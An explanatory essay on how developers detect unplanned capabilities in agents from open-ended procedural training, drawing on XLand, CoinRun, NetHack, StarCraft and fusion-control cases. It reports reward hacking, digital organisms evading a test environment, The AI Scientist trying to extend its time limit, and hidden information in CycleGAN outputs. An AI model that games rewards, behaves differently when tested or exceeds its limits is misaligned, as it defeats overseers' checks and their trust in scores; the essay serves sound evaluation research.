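# Detecting unplanned capabilities in agents trained on open-ended procedural tasks

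## How open-ended procedural training works and what an unplanned capability is

An agent is a system that takes observations from an environment and chooses actions in it. Most developers train an agent for a known job and then test it on that job. Some agents instead go through open-ended procedural training, in which a computer program keeps generating new tasks for them, sometimes millions. Such an agent can finish training with unplanned capabilities, which are skills that nobody aimed for or thought to test. These are hard to find because the developers know which program generated the tasks and which outcomes earned reward, but they don't have a list of what the agent has learned to do.

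These agents learn mainly by reinforcement learning. An agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions and is usually a neural network. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations. A new policy acts more or less at random. After billions of steps it may collect reward very well, and the training procedure doesn't require anyone to know how it does so.

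In the simplest setting, the agent plays one fixed game until it plays it well. Procedural training replaces that game with a task generator, a program that produces the world, the goal and any other players. Training becomes open-ended when the stream of tasks keeps adapting to the agent and has no fixed endpoint. The generator proposes a task, the agent tries it, and the result affects what the generator supplies next. As the agent improves, the generator drops tasks that have become too easy to learn from, and the agent can start learning from tasks that were once too hard.

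### XLand

XLand, a simulated 3D playground that the AI company DeepMind built in 2021, shows the loop in detail. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a combination of a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world consists of terrain with ramps and raised floors, loose objects (cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours), and starting positions for up to three players. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds; the other removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to where it started.

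Every player has a goal built from a few physical relations: near, on, see, hold, and their negations. "Hold a yellow sphere" is a complete goal. Longer goals join relations with "and" and "or". For example, a player might earn reward either for holding a purple sphere close to a yellow one, or for standing close to the yellow one with an opponent in view who has not picked it up. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's is to stay out of sight. The co-players are also policies, ranging from one that never moves to strong agents from earlier in training. An episode lasts 900 steps, and the agent earns one point for each step on which its goal is met. The agent receives a first-person picture and its own goal, but not the other players' goals or its own score, so it has to judge from the picture whether it has succeeded.

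A task drawn at random from this space is likely to be useless for training a given agent, because the agent either cannot do it at all or can already do it. Stooke and colleagues therefore filtered proposed tasks with a method they call dynamic task generation. The agent and a control policy that acts at random each play a proposed task ten times. The system keeps the task only if the agent rarely scores high and usually beats the control policy, and the control policy does badly. One example setting in the paper admits a task only if the agent beats the control policy by at least 2 points in all ten episodes. Another rejects any task on which the agent ever scores above 450 of the possible 900.

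The thresholds change during training. DeepMind trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds, and periodically compared them on tasks kept out of training. When one agent did at least as well as another across the whole range of scores and better at some point in it, the system replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger and slightly altered the copy's thresholds. This process ran inside a slower loop of five generations. New agents began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation, then continued learning from reward, with that best agent also joining the pool of co-players. In the first two generations, an agent that reached its goal was then rewarded for undoing it and for reaching it again, which encouraged it to move objects around. Each final-generation agent trained on about 3.4 million different tasks, according to DeepMind's *Generally capable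 agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). When Stooke and colleagues removed the task filter, the agents' 10th-percentile score across tasks, which measures the weak end of their range, fell by about 65%.

Over the generations, the co-players grew stronger, the games became more competitive, and the goals offered fewer alternative ways to score. These trends resulted from how the filter responded to the agents, and the developers did not set them directly. A developer who wanted to infer an agent's skills from its training tasks would therefore first have to find out what those tasks were, and even a complete log of all 3.4 million would not show how the agent approached them.

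*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's next version, which added rules of the world that the designers could partly or wholly hide from the agent. The same loop now runs with language models in place of game-playing agents. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes generators that create tasks and tools around an agent's weaknesses or emerging abilities. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) traces the idea from POET, a 2019 system that evolved environments and agents together, to GenEnv. In GenEnv, a learned simulator sets tasks for a language-model agent, and a curriculum reward keeps those tasks at the edge of the agent's ability.

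Surprise is arguably part of what makes training open-ended. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended for an observer if its products are both novel (however much the observer has learned, something harder to predict is still to come) and learnable (seeing more of the history improves the observer's predictions). They apply this definition to saved copies of AdA, the agent from the second XLand, with a human observer trying to predict what the agent will be able to do next. On their reading, AdA is open-ended for about a month of training, after which the novelty levels off. If they are right, training is not open-ended for a developer who can list every resulting capability in advance. The definition also gives some reason for hope, because developers can get better at anticipating a learnable system's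 surprises as they see more of its history.

### Capability, behaviour, propensity and goal

Suppose an XLand agent tags an opponent who is carrying a cube. The tag is a behaviour. The agent's propensity is how often it tags opponents in such situations, its capability is whether it could tag one reliably if the situation called for it, and its goal is what the tagging was meant to achieve. People often confuse these four, which causes problems when the aim is to find out what an agent can do.

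A capability is something an agent can do reliably under stated conditions, whether or not it normally does it. "Reliably" excludes luck, since a random policy will sometimes bump into the right sphere. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present in a language model if average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability for one task at a time and requires the probability of success to exceed zero by a set margin. Stating the conditions is just as important, because an agent may cross a room reliably with the lights on but fail with them off, and the claim that it "can navigate" doesn't specify which of these a developer has checked.

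Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put the contrast with propensity in one line: a capability is what a system can do, a propensity what it tends to do. The two also behave differently in the mathematics. In the standard model that Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from, the chance of success on a task is

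P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the system's capability, b the difficulty of the task and a the sharpness of the change from failure to success. When θ equals b the chance is one half, and more capability always helps. More of a propensity may not. Take their example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), and a system misses it by being too cautious or too reckless. They therefore multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, which gives a hill with a band of good values in the middle. If the upper limit of the band goes to infinity, the hill turns back into the capability curve.

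This matters for detection because a propensity can hide a capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. An evaluator who sees only the score may mistake disinclination for inability.

An agent can also keep its skills in a new setting but pursue a goal its designers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with generated levels, in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent dodged enemies and obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. These runs did not establish what goal the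 agent had learned, because "move right" and "move towards the wall at the end" both fitted them. Further experiments favoured "move right".

### Planned or unplanned, visible or latent

A capability is planned if the developers aimed for it or listed it in advance for testing, and unplanned otherwise. It is visible if it shows in ordinary use, and latent if it appears only after some change, such as a new goal, a better prompt or a little further training. In XLand, an unusual world can bring out a latent capability the way a prompt can. Planned and unplanned capabilities can each be visible or latent, and XLand provides something close to an example of each combination.

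Finding an object and holding it is planned and visible. The goals call for it directly, and the agent does it all the time.

Leading another player to a chosen spot is a planned capability, and latent in a loose sense. The team wrote a test in which a co-player follows the agent, and the agent earns reward when the co-player stands on a particular floor. The agent failed completely at first, but after 100 million further training steps, which took about half an hour, it led the co-player there consistently. *The Master Key Hypothesis* would not call this skill latent, because it defines a latent capability as one that prompting or steering the network's internal activity can bring out, and treats one that needs explicit training as absent. The argument for the looser usage is that the extra training was tiny, roughly one two-thousandth of the steps each final-generation agent had already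 taken, and that agents trained from scratch for the same number of steps earned no reward on most of the tasks the team tried. This is good evidence that earlier training had taught the agent much of what it needed, but it doesn't show that the finished skill was already there.

Trial and error is an example of a visible, unplanned capability. When the agent had to arrange three cubes under awkward constraints, it shuffled them, looked at the result, and repeated this until the arrangement satisfied its goal. Stooke and colleagues suggest that trial and error is a general fallback for situations the agent cannot solve directly. The early reward for doing and undoing may have encouraged it, though that is a guess.

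Unplanned and latent capabilities are an awkward class, because confirming one removes it from the class. For example, the world generator always provided access to raised floors, so an agent that could build its own ramp had no need to do so in training. Placed in a world with no ramp, the agent threw objects about until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, froze it there with its gadget and walked up. DeepMind saw this only because somebody had written a test that required it, and writing the test put ramp-building on a list, so the skill no longer belongs in this class. Without the test, it would have stayed unplanned and latent, and no one would have known about it.

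### Why the reward does not list the skills

XLand's reward function checks whether certain relations hold, not how they came to hold. Stooke and colleagues keep the goal "hold a purple sphere or hold a yellow sphere" and vary the rest of the task. In an open world with both spheres in sight, the agent only needs to walk to the nearer one. If walls are in the way, it needs memory. If the sphere is on a high floor, the agent may have to use another object to get there. If a co-player tags the agent on sight, the agent may have to hide or tag first. All of these skills earn the same reward for the same goal, so someone who reads only the goal will predict walking and picking up, but not memory, using other objects, hiding or tagging.

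Skills also transfer between tasks. The team left hide and seek out of training, yet later versions of the agent played both roles better than earlier ones. The team hypothesizes that training included many games in which one player had to see another while the other was busy with something else, and that the agent applied what it learned there to hide and seek. This seems plausible but would be hard to prove, because that would require tracing a skill back through millions of tasks. If it is even roughly right, the number of training tasks does not limit the number of skills an agent can acquire, because skills from different games can combine in a game that the generator never produced.

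The reward in CoinRun also left the goal ambiguous. When the coin was always at the end of the level, rewarding agents for reaching it also rewarded them for running right. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Varied levels can therefore rule out some of the goals a reward might teach, but only if the developers have thought of the ambiguity or the generator happens to remove it.

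### An inference problem

Evaluators must infer everything such an agent can do, including on tasks nobody has set, from its results on a finite set of tasks under particular conditions. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present, and robustly present. These claims need very different evidence. Repeated success on a fair sample of tasks supports robust presence for tasks of that sort. A few successes are enough to show partial presence if luck can be ruled out. A claim of absence covers every condition under which the capability might have appeared.

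Failures give some information about an agent's abilities. If an agent's true chance of success on a task is p, the chance that it fails 128 independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^128, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.023. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* treats success as effectively impossible below this threshold. That is sensible for studying how training turns failure into reliable success, but the threshold is rather high for a developer worried about rare but serious skills, because an agent with a 1% chance of success will still fail all 128 attempts more than a quarter of the time.

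More attempts would shrink that uncertainty at a known rate, but they would not help a developer discover the ramp-building skill. In worlds where every floor already had a ramp, the agent could have gone through a million episodes without needing to build one, and the record would have looked like strong evidence that it lacked the skill. To draw conclusions about untried conditions, a developer needs a further assumption, for instance that the untried tasks resemble the tried ones in whatever respect brings out the skill. When the capability is unplanned, the developer does not know what that respect is.

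## Surprising behaviours found by accident

Developers may discover a skill by accident, without knowing to look for it. Someone watches a recording or looks into an unusual number and finds the agent doing something nobody had in mind. This is the oldest way to detect unplanned capabilities. It requires a record of what the agent did, someone to examine it, and an expectation that the record contradicts. It finds one behaviour at a time and does not show how many others remain.

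*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of surprising behaviours from digital evolution, in which a computer copies programs or designs with random changes, and the copies that score or reproduce best survive. Its sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), adds 26 first-hand accounts, mostly from reinforcement learning and language models, and 16 of these are newly documented. Few of the systems in either collection trained on an endless stream of generated tasks as the XLand agents did. But as in XLand, an automatic procedure usually kept whatever scored well.

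### Scores and statistics

The most obvious sign of an unplanned behaviour is a score that looks too good. In 2024 Martin Klissarov's team trained an agent on NetHack, a text-based game from 1987 in which the player explores a dungeon newly generated for each game. The agent's task was to find the Oracle, a character several levels down. Earlier methods had often failed at this, but the new agent succeeded 40% of the time. When the team examined its games step by step, they found that it never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which makes the player's character hallucinate. During a hallucination, every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance. Often a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the code that checked for success counted this as finding the real one.

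In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cable system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search, and became suspicious when near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. These solutions produced forces too large for the simulator to store, so the value rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as a very gentle landing.

A surprisingly high score can also be legitimate. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that had to follow a trail of nutrients but could not sense where it ended. The researchers assumed that even the best organism would take one step too many and incur a small penalty. In one run, an organism scored perfectly because it had evolved a way to count its steps. The high score gave the researchers a reason to investigate, but they had to examine the organism itself to learn whether the score was legitimate.

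Other behaviours are discovered because a statistic changes in an unexpected direction. Charles Ofria found one this way during research he published with Claus Wilke and others in 2001. His digital organisms were small self-copying programs that ran faster, and so replicated faster, if they performed certain computing tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to keep faster replication from confounding the results. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

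Replication rates in the main population should then have stopped rising. They held steady for a while, then began to climb. Ofria eventually realised that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, so they passed the test and then went back to replicating quickly. He changed the inputs to match the random ones of the normal environment, but the rates kept rising. Some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that made them replicate faster. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then speed up in the main population. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

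The test let through any organism that seemed slow, so it could not reveal the problem. Ofria noticed it only because he had a second measurement from outside the test. Dharna and colleagues compare the organisms with the language model Claude 3 Opus, whose output during one evaluation included a remark that somebody might be testing it, though the organisms evaded their test without any reasoning a person could read.

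*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) is a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit of an army. The aim is to win, but by default agents are also rewarded for damaging and killing enemy units. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped build the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that agents facing the Protoss, whose shields regrow, learned to wear the shields down repeatedly and let them recover instead of finishing the enemy off. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) independently reports the same exploit. Its agents first learned to win almost every game, but then their total reward rose quickly while their win rate fell, so a developer who plotted only the reward would have missed the problem.

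The NetHack agents that "camped" on early levels are a less clear example. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition learned to stay near the top of the dungeon and kill monsters there, when the real goal was to fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface. But in the organisers' own account, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) say that entries were ranked by number of wins, then by median score. Nobody came close to winning, so median score decided the ranking. The starting character varied from game to game, so a good median depended on keeping the weak characters alive.

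The organisers analysed the finalists' games to see which levels the agents explored and how they died. Some agents kept to the top levels, where the monsters are less dangerous, and a great many starved, probably because players who don't explore run out of food. But Hambro and colleagues call staying on the top levels an "intentional restriction", and programs with hand-written rules took the top three places. At least some of this behaviour was therefore probably chosen by a programmer, and so was not an unplanned capability.

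*The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the software the competition used, had already questioned whether the in-game score was enough to train an agent to win. Recent work such as *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports a separate measure of progress alongside the score.

### Videos, crashes and experts

Unplanned behaviour can go unnoticed because every metric looks right. Jakob Foerster recalls early StarCraft experiments, run without the extra rewards for damage, in which the agents' reward rose and the team thought training was going to plan. When the team watched some games, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle rather well. A second statistic, such as the win rate, would not have revealed this, because the agents' side really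 was winning.

By watching, researchers also learned how a six-legged robot could walk without putting a foot down, and why a simulated robot arm was taking five times as long as usual to learn to reach a target. The arm's main motor did not work, so it had learned to whip its elbow round and turn the whole robot with the momentum. Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to look at their simulated solutions regularly, but in open-ended training people can watch only a sample. At one minute per task, it would take more than six years of nonstop viewing to watch a single XLand agent try each of its 3.4 million training tasks once.

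Unplanned behaviour is hard to overlook when it causes a crash. In 1997 students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately choosing a square extremely far away. The opposing programs tried to enlarge their stored board to include that square, ran out of memory and forfeited. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system in which language models ran machine-learning experiments, edited its code so that the script kept launching itself until it crashed. In another run it hit its two-hour time limit and tried to extend the limit. Extending a time limit doesn't cause a crash, so a developer who relied on crashes would have missed this behaviour.

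The last sign is an objection from an expert. At the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, researchers study nuclear fusion with a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Its control system had a separate controller for each of the 19 magnetic coils. DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* describes replacing them with one neural network that learned to set all the voltages at once. Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead the project, said in a 2023 interview that the first successful agent held the plasma stable for two seconds, which impressed physicists who had doubted it was possible. It did so partly by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the controller had found a new strategy but asked the team never to use it again, because they feared it would eventually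 break something. The team then retrained the network without access to those coils.

The first controller succeeded by the measure used to train the network, but people objected to it because they knew something about the machine that the reward left out. Lehman and colleagues report a similar case from geophysics, in which an algorithm inferred underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions. Its answers scored very well until an expert looked at them and said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them.

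### Capabilities that leave no sign

All of these behaviours changed something that a person was looking at, but many capabilities would not. An unused skill leaves no trace, as with ramp-building in worlds that already had ramps, and a rarely used one may leave a trace too small to see. Suppose a new skill turns complete failure into complete success in one training task in 10,000. Across an XLand agent's 3.4 million tasks, it would produce 340 successes but raise the average score by only 0.01% of the maximum, which nobody would notice on a training curve.

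Some systems produce the expected result in an unexpected way. CycleGAN, an image-translation method, learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and the maps back into photographs. A map omits much of a photograph's detail, so the network hid that detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. In one example, a white roof with black dots became plain grey on the map, but the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph. Someone checking only the map would not have noticed a problem. CycleGAN is not an agent, but an agent that passes information to another agent, or to a later copy of itself, could in principle do the same.

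A system may also hide a capability specifically when someone tests for it. If Ofria had measured replication only in his test environment, he would have concluded that his filter worked.

Researchers can also observe a surprising result without recognising its importance. Carole Knibbe noticed that the size of her simulated organisms' genomes, including the non-coding parts, varied with the mutation rate. She thought this was trivial until a chance meeting in a corridor with the bioinformatician Laurent Duret, who told her that the result about the non-coding parts was a notable new finding. Her result concerned a pattern in evolved genomes, but researchers could easily overlook the importance of an unfamiliar skill in the same way.

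### New skills and exploits

An exploit earns reward through a gap between what the designers specified and what they wanted. Dharna and colleagues distinguish gaps in the reward, as with the StarCraft shields, from gaps in the environment, as with the hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes, though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy. For example, the StarCraft team stopped agents from handing over to the built-in AI by changing the rules at the edge of the battlefield. If the team had instead penalised agents for leaving, the same behaviour would have counted as a flaw in the reward rather than the environment.

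To find out what an agent can do, it is more useful to ask which abilities would remain if the loophole were closed. The organism that counted its steps would lose nothing, because counting is a good way to do the task as intended. Feldt's aircraft controller would have no relevant ability left, since it never braked an aircraft safely. The StarCraft agents that ran off the battlefield had learned to leave an area and perhaps little else.

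Some behaviours are both skills and exploits. The shield-farming agents described in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* had already learned to win. To prolong a battle, they presumably also had to keep their own units alive and control how much damage they did. A better reward would remove the incentive to prolong fights, but the agents might well keep the ability. The hallucinating NetHack agent had to find a particular monster, kill it, eat it and survive until the right image came up. Earlier algorithms had never found this trick, and Klissarov's team suspected that their method reached rarer parts of the game by exploring more deeply. The tokamak controller held the plasma, but in a way that the physicists had good reason to forbid.

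Developers usually respond to an exploit by fixing the reward or the environment and retraining the agent. That may well stop the behaviour, but if they treat the exploit only as a bug, they may never ask what other capabilities the agent might have.

### What the collections can prove

The evidence that surprising behaviours occur across many fields is strong. One reliable case is enough to show that something can happen, and the two collections contain dozens, covering simulated creatures, video games, robots, image translation, language models and a fusion reactor. Similar tricks also appear under different training methods, which suggests that no single algorithm causes them.

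How often they occur is another matter. The number of stories in a collection depends on a chain of factors:

K = N × u × d × r × c

Here K is the number of published stories, N the number of systems that researchers trained, u the average number of unplanned behaviours per system, d the share of those behaviours that people notice, r the share of noticed behaviours that they submit, and c the share of submissions that the editors publish. For the 2018 collection, K is 32 and c is about 0.36, since the editors chose from 90 submissions. Nobody knows the other values. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers trained 10,000 systems and submitted a tenth of what they noticed. One unplanned behaviour for every ten systems, with people noticing 90% of them, would produce 90 submissions. Ten unplanned behaviours per system, with people noticing 0.9% of them, would also produce 90. The collection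 would look the same in both cases, although the second has a hundred times as many unplanned behaviours, almost all of them unnoticed.

The way these stories were collected also favours some kinds over others. Lehman and colleagues call their selection a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues asked for cases that surprised the system's creators, "especially" ones that could be seen as unsafe, and also approached researchers who had told them good stories before. This is a sensible way to collect instructive examples, but less striking behaviours, such as a robot learning to open a second type of door, are unlikely to be included. The large share of exploits in the collections is therefore weak evidence of their share among all unplanned behaviours.

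Other surprises are lost before anyone collects them. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers tend to see unexpected behaviour as an obstacle to the question they were studying, that surprise is subjective and fits badly into a scientific paper, and that papers usually report only the final, successful experiments. Stories passed on by word of mouth can change, and the NetHack case suggests that publication does not always prevent this.

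Both collections nevertheless describe surprise as common. Experienced researchers evidently believe this, and it may be right, but a count of collected stories cannot establish how often surprises happen. Lehman and colleagues suggested surveying researchers about how often their systems surprise them. A survey would measure how often researchers remember being surprised, but it would miss behaviours they never noticed.

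## Why a fixed test suite covers less as the task generator grows

Instead of relying on chance observations, developers can run a held-out suite, a fixed set of test tasks kept out of training, on every new agent and compare the scores. It is less clear how much of an agent's full range of abilities the suite covers, because the suite stays the same while the generator may produce more kinds of task.

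### XLand's test set

XLand's generator builds each world by placing tiles on a grid. Stooke and colleagues estimated that a 9 by 9 grid allows more than 10^16 layouts. That estimate treats rotated and mirrored versions as one layout and counts only layouts where every ramp connects properly and a player can get around at least half the area.

The generator can build goals from about 200 physical relations. Stooke and colleagues estimate that there are more than 10^37 different two-player games in which each player's goal offers three alternatives and each alternative combines three relations. (With exactly 200 relations, their formula gives between 2 × 10^34 and 5 × 10^36, so the exponent is approximate.) Even the lowest of these figures gives more than 10^50 combinations when every game is paired with every layout, without counting the different object placements or co-players.

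The test set contains 1,678 pairs of a world and a game, fewer than one in 10^46 of the possible pairs. The agent plays each pair with seven different co-players, which makes 11,746 tasks.

This tiny fraction is weak evidence by itself that a test suite is inadequate. The accuracy of the suite's results depends on how many tasks it contains and how they were chosen. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters is about as accurate in a country of 100 million people as in one of 1 million.

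### What a clean record rules out

The calculation for 128 failed attempts at one task also works for a whole suite. Let p be the share of all tasks on which an agent would show some behaviour, and n the number of tasks that a developer draws independently and at random. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is then given by:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

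The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Medical researchers call it the rule of three and apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial. It appeared in the medical literature as early as 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Ruling out even fairly common events takes many tests. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, calculates that an auditor needs 2,995 clean trials to put an error rate below one in 1,000.

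With 11,746 tests, the limit is about 0.026%, or one task in 3,900. A behaviour at that rate would have occurred in nearly 870 of an XLand agent's 3.4 million training tasks. The formula doesn't include the size of the task space, so the limit would be the same whether XLand had ten games or 10^37.

The formula doesn't strictly apply to XLand's test set, because it requires draws that are independent and come from the tasks the developer cares about, and the test set meets neither condition.

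The seven versions of each world-game pair share a layout and a goal. If a behaviour depends only on those, the seven versions amount to a single test, so n falls to 1,678 and the limit rises to one task in 560. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out a similar problem in developers' published results. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and one Anthropic result counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. Neither number can simply be used as a count of independent trials.

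Stooke and colleagues also skewed their test set on purpose. They worried that random sampling would leave out much of XLand's variety, so they took equal numbers of games from different levels of competitiveness and added worlds with features they rarely saw, such as a single central island. This is a sensible way to look for an agent's weaknesses. But if the behaviour never appears in such a test set, that result only puts an upper bound on how often it occurs in the skewed mixture, which may differ a lot from how often it occurs elsewhere.

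The size of the difference depends on how closely the two mixtures match. If no task is more than M times as common among the tasks that matter as in the test draws, the limit becomes 3M/n. With M = 100, even 11,746 independent tests could rule out only rates above about 2.6%. If some tasks that matter could never appear in the tests, as with XLand worlds that lack a ramp, M is infinite and the tests set no limit.

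The rule of three also covers only one behaviour at a time. A large generator might lead an agent to learn 10,000 behaviours, each of which occurs on one task in 100,000. In 11,746 independent tests, each behaviour has about an 11% chance of appearing, so nearly 8,900 of them would probably stay hidden. If no two occur together, the hidden ones would turn up on almost 9% of tasks. A growing generator can therefore make a suite less informative by adding many rare behaviours, even though the upper limit on each one's probability stays the same. Estimating their combined probability is a separate problem, which *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses for kinds of failure that testers have not yet seen.

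### Three ways to miss a skill

Some tasks could have been in the suite but happened not to be drawn. Adding more tests will narrow this gap at the rate the formula gives.

Other tasks cannot be in the suite because the designers' vocabulary cannot express them. Every relation in an XLand goal either holds or fails at a single moment, and none refers to the past. A goal can therefore require an agent to keep a purple sphere near a yellow one, but not to touch the purple sphere first and the yellow one afterwards. Drawing ten times as many tasks from the generator would not produce such a task, so somebody has to extend the vocabulary or write the task by hand.

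A skill can also go unnoticed on a task in the suite if the score doesn't depend on that skill. In one XLand game, the agent had to put either of two spheres on a certain floor, while a co-player wanted to put one of them on a different floor. Both spheres were equally far from the agent's target, so the only reason to prefer one was to stay out of the other player's way. Stooke and colleagues found that agents increasingly avoided the conflict as training went on, but their scores against copies of themselves stayed about the same. The team could see the change because it recorded which sphere each agent chose. The scores alone would not have revealed it, however many such games the agent played.

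### How a broad measure can hide a narrow skill

Even when a skill does change a score, the change can disappear once developers summarise thousands of scores. Stooke and colleagues summarise theirs with unusual care. A plain average would give too much weight to games where large scores are possible, so they first compare the agent's score on each game with the best that known agents can achieve:

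normalised score = agent's score against the hardest mix of co-players / best known mix of agents' score under the same condition

The best mix is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by switching alone. The team then sorts the normalised scores from lowest to highest and reads off the value at each percentile from 0 (the agent's worst result) to 50 (its median). The team ranks one agent above another only if at least one of its 51 values is higher and none is lower. The final agent reached 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. Its scores could exceed 100% because the team compared it with a fixed set of earlier agents.

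The list stops at the median so that an agent that excels at fewer than half the games and fails at the rest ranks below an all-rounder. But this also makes narrow skills easy to miss. For example, an agent might have normalised scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on five games, then learn a trick that doubles its best score to 1.8. Every value up to the median of 0.7 would stay the same, so this measure would show no improvement.

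Sorting can also mask a skill in the lower half. If the same agent had instead learned to hide, its score on that game might have risen from 0.5 to 0.9 while its score on another game fell from 0.9 to 0.5. The sorted list would then be identical to the original, so the summary would show neither the new skill nor the new weakness.

Averages can cause the same problem. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, trained agents to play Craftax, a survival game with generated worlds, and had a language model write extra training levels. In the main version of their system, the model built each new level on an earlier one that the agent was in the middle of learning. In another version, the model started from an earlier level picked at random. The average returns were fairly close, at 48.55 and 46.44 respectively, but agents from the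 main version defeated an enemy called the Gnome Warrior 14.7% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those from the random version.

The researchers could see this because they checked Craftax's list of named achievements one by one, which works only for skills that someone thought to list.

### A suite frozen at one date

The two conditions that Hughes and colleagues set for open-endedness, novelty and learnability, help explain why suites go out of date. Let ℓ(t, T) be the expected error when an observer who has watched a system up to time t predicts what it will produce at a later time T. Novelty requires that, for every t and every later T, there is some still later time T′ at which

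ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).

Learnability requires that, whenever t < t′ < T,

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

A fixed test suite covers the skills its designers expected when they wrote it. If training is open-ended from their point of view, then however poorly those expectations fit the agent at a given later time, they will fit some still later agent worse. Open-ended training is also learnable, which means that designers who keep watching it will form better expectations of the same future agent and can revise the suite accordingly.

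The prediction error has to keep reaching new highs, but those highs could approach a ceiling, for example 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on. In that case, an old suite might remain quite useful for a long time.

A good test suite starts to go out of date when the task generator produces new kinds of task that lead to new kinds of skill. A generator that only rearranges familiar worlds can run forever without causing this. Hughes and colleagues give a similar example of a television that shows random static. Every picture is different, but once viewers have learned what static is like, they have nothing more to learn, so the television is not open-ended.

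### From fixed settings to generated code

Generators have become much better at producing new kinds of task since 2019. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes training two-legged walkers on obstacle courses defined by five settings: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and ground roughness. Each setting had a maximum, so a tester could have covered the main combinations reasonably well.

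*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these settings with small neural networks that generate the shape of the ground. The paper measured progress by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard when they first appeared and were later solved. With the original settings, this count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds of training because the system was running out of new courses, but with the neural networks it kept rising through all 60,000 rounds, slowing only slightly after 30,000. A fixed test suite of regular stumps, gaps and steps would have represented few of the landscapes the walkers were now crossing.

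The next step was to let a language model write the tasks. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), the model proposes a task in words, then writes code for the world, the reward and a check for success. The starting tasks contained no moving objects, but later ones included moving platforms, buttons and levers. The system was still creating and solving interesting new tasks when the runs ended, though the team had the resources only for short runs. Someone writing a test suite from the starting tasks would have had little reason to include moving objects.

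Generated code also makes it less certain whether an agent has succeeded. XLand judges success with one fixed formula. In OMNI-EPIC, the model writes a new check for each task, and in a study with 50 participants these checks agreed with human judgement 72.7% of the time. If developers built a suite from such tasks, some of the recorded failures could be on skills that the agent had.

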